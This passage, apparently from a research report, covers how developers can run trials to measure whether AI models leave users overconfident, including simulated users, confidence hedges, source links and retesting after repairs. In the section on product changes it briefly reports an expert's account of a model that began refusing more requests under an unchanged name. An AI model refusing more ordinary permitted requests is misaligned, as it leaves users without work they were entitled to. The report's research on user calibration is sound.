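*An average can hide the people who are badly misled.* Average overconfidence is 3 points if every user is overconfident by 3 points, but also if 95% of users are perfectly calibrated and 5% are overconfident by 60 points. The second case is far more dangerous, and only the distribution of individual results reveals it. Because 20 questions measure one person imprecisely, the developer should compare the spread of those results with what chance alone would produce. It is also useful to report the share of answers that people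 gave with at least 90% confidence and got wrong, and to report beginners' results separately.

*People may not have finished forming an opinion of the AI.* In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy was different for each task. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule would justify. Someone who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task also began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the first task was no guide to its accuracy on the second.

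After an hour with a product, people may still be acting on what they believed beforehand. The developer can check whether reliance is still rising or falling at the end of the session, as it was in Møller and colleagues' video study. The trial should present documents in random order, because a few easy ones at the start could raise trust in everything that follows.

Longer trials are possible. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, registered a two-week experiment with about 1,500 people who install a browser extension. The extension leaves Google's AI summaries in place for some, hides them for others, and gives the rest a more AI-centered page. The registered main outcomes are clicks, scrolling and time, but adding a few factual questions with confidence ratings would let the same design test calibration. Such trials need relatively few people because each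 person makes many searches. Agarwal and Sen's pilots suggested that about 125 people per arm could be enough to detect a 5-point change in clicks.

*The product may change during or after the trial.* One of Paskov and colleagues' experts described a model that began refusing more requests while keeping the same name, so people early and late in a study would have used different systems. A developer testing its own product can prevent this by freezing the model, its instructions and its settings. Many developers build on another company's model and need that company to guarantee that it won't change. Any developer can check for changes by saving a few hundred requests and replies, sending the requests again after the trial, and comparing the replies. If the replies differ noticeably, the trial's result applies to an earlier version of the product.

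Expectations are harder to control, because participants know whether they are using an AI. Someone who expects it to be brilliant may be more confident whatever it says, which affects the comparison with people who have no AI. Expectations affect the comparison between the current and new versions less, because the developer can keep people from knowing which one they have.

### Simulated users as a first screen

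Language models could in principle replace human participants. A developer can tell a model to act as a 12-year-old who is weak in fractions, let it talk to the tutor, test it, and repeat this thousands of times in an afternoon. Experiments on whether this predicts what real 12-year-olds would do have had mostly discouraging results so far.

*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (Borchers, Vie and Azevedo, 2026) makes one of the most direct comparisons between a model's estimates of student success and real students' results. It used 630 steps from chemistry problems that ten students had solved while thinking aloud. At each step, GPT-4.1 estimated the student's chance of getting the next step right from what the student had just said. Its estimates averaged 69%, but the students succeeded about 36% of the time. When it was also given the problem and the student's previous work,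 its estimates rose to 83%. It was barely better than chance at predicting which steps students would get right, with areas under the curve of 0.53 and 0.57.

When Borchers and colleagues asked for a yes or no instead of a probability, the model predicted success on 42% of steps without the extra information, which is much closer to the truth. It still predicted poorly which steps would succeed. The study had few students and used a model that is now old, but an error of 33 to 47 points is far larger than a margin of 5.

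One reason may be that models have trouble imitating people who know less. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared the distribution of schoolchildren's scores with that of models playing schoolchildren, on a scale where 0 means the two are identical. A second sample of real children differed from the first by 0.006, while leading models differed by 0.634 to 0.773. Random guessing was closer, at 0.518, and more capable models matched the children less well. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), researchers prompted models to answer like people learning a second language. The prompts could lower the models' scores but didn't reliably reproduce the learners' errors.

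Simulated people are also too alike. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that models imitating particular consumers were unrealistically accurate about the definitions of fees, and that their judgments of fairness matched people's on average but varied less. A developer who took the standard deviation from simulated users could badly underestimate how many people the trial needs. If simulated overconfidence had a standard deviation of 0.10 and real overconfidence 0.20, the formula would give 63 people per arm when the trial needed 252.

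Language models are also poor substitutes for people in studies of trust in AI. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) used language models to repeat an experiment in which people saw the start of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the answer or look the question up. People had accepted 83% to 90% of answers that began with a strong expression of certainty and 6% to 15% of those that began with a weak one. One small model always looked the answer up, and another accepted at least two-thirds of answers even when the wording was weak.

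Even the best simulated user's rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average. Its estimates of how reliance varied between subjects such as law and mathematics were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the experiment with new people would have given an error of about 3.5 points. All their models were fairly old and openly available, so the strongest current models might do better.

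Results also depend on which model plays the user. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the customer-service agent's success rate varied from 67% to 76%. On the tasks that real Americans also did, the agent's success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 15 points. Simulated users made the hardest tasks look harder than they were and some moderate ones look easier. The average gap was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

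The most encouraging result comes from *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that tracks what its simulated user knows. *KnowSim* divides a topic into a map of concepts. The simulated user starts out knowing some of them, can't fully understand a concept before learning the ones it depends on, and learns less when too many new ideas arrive together. Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with 705 conversations in which people at three levels of knowledge learned about mathematics or professional subjects from different AI assistants.

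When the assistants had noticeably different effects on people, the simulator picked the better one 73% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It matched novices most closely. The simulations also suggested that the best assistant depends on the learner, with DeepSeek V4 teaching novices most and Gemini 3.1 Pro serving advanced users best. But the simulator does not model forgetting within a session. Lee and colleagues also compared it with people's knowledge and ratings, not their confidence in their answers, so it provides no evidence about overconfidence.

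A tool that picks the better of two versions three times out of four is useful for narrowing ten ideas down to three before a pilot, as long as the developer expects to discard a good one sometimes. Simulated users are also useful for rehearsing the trial. They can show whether a planted error appears on the screen, whether the software records every answer, whether a question has two defensible answers, and whether a tutor gets stuck in a loop. They can't establish how overconfident real users will be, how much their overconfidence will vary, or whether the result will fall within the trial's margin. Before relying on a simulator for more than rehearsal, a developer should check that it reproduces the human results of an earlier trial.

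### What developers and regulators do now

Developers' safety tests mainly measure what the model does. Anthropic's standard safety evaluations of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, assess how the model handles requests related to the company's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. Such evaluations can detect harmful replies, but they can't measure how confident a reader becomes after reading a harmless one.

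OpenAI built its Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group to follow learning with AI over time, and is validating it in a randomized trial. According to Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026), the suite tracks how using AI affects persistence, motivation and creative problem-solving. Asking students to predict their scores would add a calibration test to such a trial with little extra work.

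Duolingo, the language-learning company, has tested how its staff respond to wrong AI output. According to ZenML, a software vendor that collects case studies, the company took old recordings of its English exam in which nobody had cheated, added false AI alerts suggesting that the person had copied text, and gave them to the exam's human reviewers as normal work. The reviewers consistently scored above 90% on genuine cases, but those scores couldn't show whether they would accept a false alert. Because the sessions were old, the test harmed no exam-taker, and other developers could use the same method.

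Microsoft researchers Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on reliance on generative AI. They advised developers to test any measure meant to reduce overreliance in the setting where it will be used, because such measures can backfire.

Outside the companies, the UK AI Security Institute has compared what people learn about politics from chatbots and from search engines, and Zhang and colleagues measured the calibration of novices who used chatbots for biology. Both studies tested existing models, and neither was a condition of releasing a product. No developer seems to have published a measurement, made before a release, of whether its users are right as often as they think they are.

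The law doesn't obviously push developers to run such a trial before release. Paskov and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, and that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly. They also write that current methods mostly compare AI systems with each other and often fail to measure how the systems affect users. A duty to evaluate a model doesn't necessarily include a duty to test the people who use it. Regulators also have no agreed method to adopt. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* says that evaluation of advanced AI has "virtually no established standards of best practice", and nobody has yet piloted its 33 guidelines.

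Some companies may have tested users' calibration privately. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns, and only one of the experts worked for an AI company.

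## Changing the product and testing it again

If the trial shows that users are too confident, the developer can change how the AI words its answers, what evidence appears beside them, or how much users have to do for themselves. Lowering confidence in everything the AI writes isn't enough, because users will then doubt its right answers as well as its wrong ones.

### Hedging the wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much the placement of hedges matters. They used recordings of a puzzle game in which a person can see the target pattern and an AI can see the 24 pieces, many of which look alike. The person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral piece", and the AI picks and places one. The person can't see the board, so a wrong choice may go unnoticed.

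The researchers showed 210 people moments from these games and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each person saw one version of its messages.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges only on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
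| Description, with hedges where the AI was unsure | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

When the researchers put hedges only on wrong moves, acceptance of the hedged moves fell from 59% to 34%. But they needed the answer key to place the hedges, and a real product doesn't have one.

In the more realistic version, a hedge appeared whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high. Of the 42 hedged moves, 13 were right, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the 29 wrong ones fell from 57% to 41%, which could be chance. The researchers didn't test whether the fall for right moves alone was significant, but people in this group were clearly worse at telling right moves from wrong ones than people who saw the well-placed hedges.

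Of the hedged moves, 69% were wrong, but about 64% of all the moves were wrong, so hedges placed at random would have done nearly as well. The problem would be worse in a more accurate product. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that hedging the more uncertain half of the moves would mark 57% to 68% of the wrong ones and 41% to 48% of the right ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and hedges 60% of the wrong answers and 45% of the right ones. It would hedge 60 wrong answers and 405 right ones, and users would soon have good reason to ignore the hedges.

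Participants only said what they would do about a recorded move, whereas in a live game they could have asked the AI to explain its move. The AI could also have asked "Which pink piece?" before moving, but a newer model, GPT-5.5, asked for clarification only about 6% of the time when the researchers replayed the instructions to it.

The precise description may be the most useful result for developers. It cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones unchanged, and developers can use it without knowing which answers are wrong. People could compare the description with what they had asked for. A summarizer could similarly replace "the drug prevents migraines" with "people on the drug had 1.5 fewer migraine days a month in a 12-week trial".

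A permanent notice that the AI can make mistakes is the easiest hedge to add, but it appears beside both right and wrong answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a randomized trial published in *Medical Education* that, according to its title, found that such warnings fail.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, built a system that chooses hedges for a language model's answers. It starts with an estimate of confidence, which can come from how sure the answer sounds, the probabilities the model assigned to its words, or how often the model gives the same answer when asked again. The system corrects this estimate using earlier answers known to be right or wrong. If answers with an estimate of 90% were right 60% of the time, it lowers 90% to 60%. It then looks up phrases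 that sound about 60% sure, and a language model rewrites the answer with them.

In tests with five open models and three sets of questions, the rewriting improved calibration by up to 58% on the kind of questions used to tune it. But language models judged how confident the phrases sounded, so a developer would have to check the phrases with real readers. The correction also keeps the estimates in the same order, so if the model was surer of a wrong answer than of a right one, the rewritten answers will still sound that way. The method can therefore reduce overconfidence without improving discrimination, which was the weak point of the AI's own hedges in the puzzle experiment. Even when wording matches a model's confidence, people may get better at judging its answers without giving better answers themselves, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

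A phrase that conveys the right level of confidence in English may not do so in translation. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026), seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages read AI-written answers with hedges of different strengths and gave a percentage range for how confident the AI seemed in each answer. The midpoints of these ranges averaged 58% for Italian, 50% for English and 47% for Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher numbers to the phrases meant to sound unsure, and Japanese speakers gave lower numbers to the phrases meant to sound sure.

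An AI wrote the phrases for each language separately, so the differences may come from its word choices as well as from the readers. Either way, a developer who tunes hedges in English and translates them could leave Italian readers overconfident and Japanese readers underconfident. The models were also better calibrated in English than in the other languages, so developers need to check both the confidence estimate and the phrases in each language.

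### Showing confidence as a label

People interpret even numeric labels such as "85% confident" differently. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

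The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water the plant every day. The researchers assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. On a five-point accuracy scale, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so the arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small. When people learned whether the answer was right, their trust fell further if the AI had seemed confident.

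A developer could make a label harder to misread by writing "About 7 in 10 answers like this are right" and checking the claim against the product's record.

Showing the AI's confidence can also change how people judge themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 40 predictions about other people's incomes on their own, then 40 with an AI that stated its confidence, then 40 more on their own. Their confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed there afterwards. An accurate confidence label could therefore improve people's judgment of the AI's answers while damaging their judgment of what they can do alone. A trial would miss that damage unless it also tested people without the AI.

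### Showing where a claim comes from

Another approach leaves the wording alone and makes the answer easier to check. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) linked each phrase in an AI summary of a medical record to the passage it came from. When the reader points at a phrase, the passage lights up in the original beside it. If the summary has invented something, the reader finds no link or sees a passage that contradicts it.

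Twenty people answered questions about records whose summaries contained real errors made by GPT-4. With the links, they got 70% right and took 1.8 minutes per question, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without them. Their confidence didn't clearly change. This is good for calibration because people without the links were about as confident but got most answers wrong. When experts had corrected the summaries, the links raised accuracy less, from 75% to 90%, and that gain could be due to chance.

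The study was small, with 40 answers in each condition on the faulty summaries, and the questions were designed to be tricky. An AI also generated the links. Experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, and Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a wrong link could make a false claim look well supported.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment that supports this worry. They showed 4,927 American adults AI search results on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding references raised people's trust in the results and their willingness to share them, whether the links were valid, broken or invented. People therefore took the presence of a link as a sign of quality, but the experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show that links made them believe false statements.

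The results of the two experiments are consistent if links help mainly the people who use them. The participants reading medical records had a question to answer and the original text on the same screen. Ordinary users often don't check the sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that people hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, with about 22% hovering and 12% clicking. If 1,000 people read a false claim, 12% click, and 70% of those notice the error, then 84 people will notice it and the other 916 will have seen a link that makes the claim look sound.

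One solution is to show the evidence without requiring a click. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from science articles. 30% of the details were wrong. One group got the whole article, another got the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third got another AI's explanation. The rates below for accepting right answers and catching wrong ones are calculated from the overall results.

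| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Caught wrong answers | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Seconds per correct judgment | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Confidence in own judgment (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Usefulness of the help (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

With the three paragraphs, people took less time and caught at least as many errors as with the whole article, though they rejected a few more right answers. The whole article seemed to work better for checking answers that summarized several parts of it, probably because the three paragraphs left out something people needed. Of the kinds of help tested, the AI explanation was the fastest to use and the worst at exposing errors. The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers told participants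 that a different AI would check each answer but instructed that AI to justify it. An explanation that argued both for and against the answer might do better.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar result from ten experiments on checking AI-written sentences. People didn't rely too much on the assistant when it showed only search results and relevant quotations, but they did when it also gave a verdict and a confidence score.

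### Making users do more of the work

When a tutor or chatbot leaves people overestimating how well they understand something, showing better evidence beside the answer may not help. The developer can instead have people do something that reveals what they don't know, as a tutor's questions do.

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) tested four chatbots with 85 students, who used them to learn an academic concept and to solve a logic puzzle about weighing coins. The first chatbot answered normally. The second had students explain its answers back in their own words and corrected them. The third offered counterarguments and quizzes on plausible alternatives. The fourth gave hints and held back the solution until the student had tried. After each task, students rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and wrote an answer, which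 a researcher marked.

Users of the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding of the concept at 4.65 but scored only 1.90 out of 3. Students who explained the answers back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. If we convert both scales linearly to 0–100, the ordinary chatbot's users were overconfident by about 28 points and the explainers by about 4. The difference in scores could be due to chance, and the paper reports no statistical test of the difference in ratings.

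The guided hints had the clearest effect on learning. On the coin puzzle, students with hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than those with the ordinary chatbot, who averaged 1.40 out of 4. Users of the counterargument version reported the most mental effort and the least frustration, but they answered only about 0.8 of the 2.5 optional quizzes it offered per task.

Each group had only about 21 students. The ordinary chatbot gave longer answers than the other three and lacked their quiz and summary buttons, so the results may reflect shorter answers or extra practice as much as the teaching method. The paper reports that the explainers finished the concept task faster than the ordinary group, but the signs of its test statistics suggest that they took longer.

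An easier way to add effort is to have people answer before they see the AI's answer. In Flanagin and Lew's trivia experiment, typing an answer first lowered people's predicted scores. It also gives people a record of what they thought on their own. In the visual-puzzle study by Cohen and colleagues, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time if they were most confident.

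That is sensible behavior if their confidence was justified, but most of their first answers were wrong, so some of the confident people were probably sticking with wrong answers. The study also can't show that answering first caused the behavior, because everyone in it answered first. No recent experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to answer before or after an AI and compared their calibration.

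The developer could go further and never show the AI's answer, which would keep people from copying its mistakes but could also remove most of the AI's benefit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right, and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. Another group answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the AI's answers, and their results didn't show this uneven pattern. But when the AI was right, they scored about 25 points lower than people who saw its answers, and so about 8 points lower than people with no help.

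Making people wait for help has had mixed results in the experiments by Fisher and Oppenheimer and by Ballotti.

### Telling people how well they judge

People might also learn to correct for a badly calibrated AI. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people use an AI's stated confidence to guess whether its answers were right. The question was which color had the most dots in a brief animation, but the colors had equal numbers of dots, so people could judge only by the AI's confidence. After each of 50 guesses, they learned whether they had been right.

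| The AI's stated confidence | Correct guesses, first ten trials | Correct guesses, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so that higher meant less accurate | 42% | 69% |

People who started out believing an overconfident AI learned to discount it within minutes. The reversed confidence scale was much harder to learn, and 44% of that group hadn't learned it by the end. The experiment made learning unusually easy, because feedback was immediate and the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones so well that an ideal guesser would have scored 97%. Real models' confidence is a weaker guide to whether they are right, and users often never find out whether an answer was correct.

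Telling people after each decision whether it was correct can also make their confidence in themselves move less towards the AI's confidence, as it did in the income experiment by Li and colleagues. Colombatto and colleagues note that researchers have done less to improve the calibration of people's confidence in themselves than of their confidence in the AI.

A product can't check every answer, but a tutor has many questions with known answers. Once a week, it could show a student, "You were 90% sure of each of 20 answers and got 13 right." A summarizer could do the same with an occasional short quiz on a document it has summarized. Paying people for accuracy made them a little more careful in the film experiments, but few products could afford to do this.

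### Why users may reject a repair that works

Developers often judge a change by how much users like it, which can favor the wrong version. In the study by Irons and colleagues, people rated the AI explanation the most useful and trusted the AI more when they had it, although they caught only about half as many errors as people who had the whole article or the three paragraphs. The explanation made the work feel easier and the AI look more reliable, and nothing told them about the errors they had missed. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) also found that people's trust in AI responses didn't always match their quality. Showing sources raised trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions.

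People tend to dislike seeing an AI's uncertainty. Li and Aral highlighted uncertain parts of search results in orange, and for some people they also highlighted the confident parts in green. Both versions lowered trust and willingness to share, though orange alone lowered them more. Li and Aral conclude that showing the AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. But nobody saw only green highlights, so the orange ones could explain the whole drop. A developer may also want trust to fall if people trust the results more than they should.

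A model that has learned to hedge well could also lose that skill in later training. Developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers, and Poelitz and colleagues cite an argument by Zhou and others that this training can penalize expressions of uncertainty.

Users don't dislike every useful change, though. All 20 people who finished the medical-records study agreed that they would use the linked summaries for their own records. In the study by Eleftheriou and colleagues, students with hints learned more, but ratings of trust and user experience didn't clearly differ among the four chatbots. A developer who had looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to choose the hints. Ratings help predict whether people will keep using a repaired product, but a trial is needed to find out whether the repair works.

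### Running the trial again

After a repair, the developer needs to run the full trial again with new participants, the same kind of questions and the same margin. Repeating only the part that the product failed could miss new harm elsewhere. For example, the AI's self-placed hedges would have looked like a modest improvement if the developer had tested them only on wrong moves, because the damage was on the right moves. Labels may also help people while they have the AI but mislead them afterwards.

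The trial version should contain all the changes that the developer plans to release together. Links might lead readers to ignore a hedge in the same sentence, since Li and Aral, as well as Łajewska and Balog, found that sources raise trust. A hedge might equally prompt more readers to follow the link. Testing each change alone would not detect either effect.

If the fix is optional, the analysis should include everyone who had access to it, whether or not they used it. Students who choose to answer a tutor's quizzes are probably more careful than those who skip them, so comparing the two groups would make the quizzes look more effective than they are.

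The trial should also include existing users. People who have learned to discount an overconfident chatbot, as Li and Steyvers's participants did, may keep discounting it after its wording improves. They would then be underconfident, while new users' confidence would be about right. The developer can recruit both groups, analyze them separately, and tell existing users what has changed.

Repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely. If a developer tries five repairs that are each worse by exactly the margin, the chance that at least one passes its trial is about 12%, up from 2.5% for a single attempt. The best result of several pilots is also likely to be partly luck, so the developer should use pilots to choose a repair and a new trial to judge it. The developer should also report how many versions failed before one passed.

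A product may pass for some uses and not for others. If a summarizer is safe for news but leaves readers of medical papers overconfident, the developer can release it for news and show readers of medical papers the original abstracts instead.
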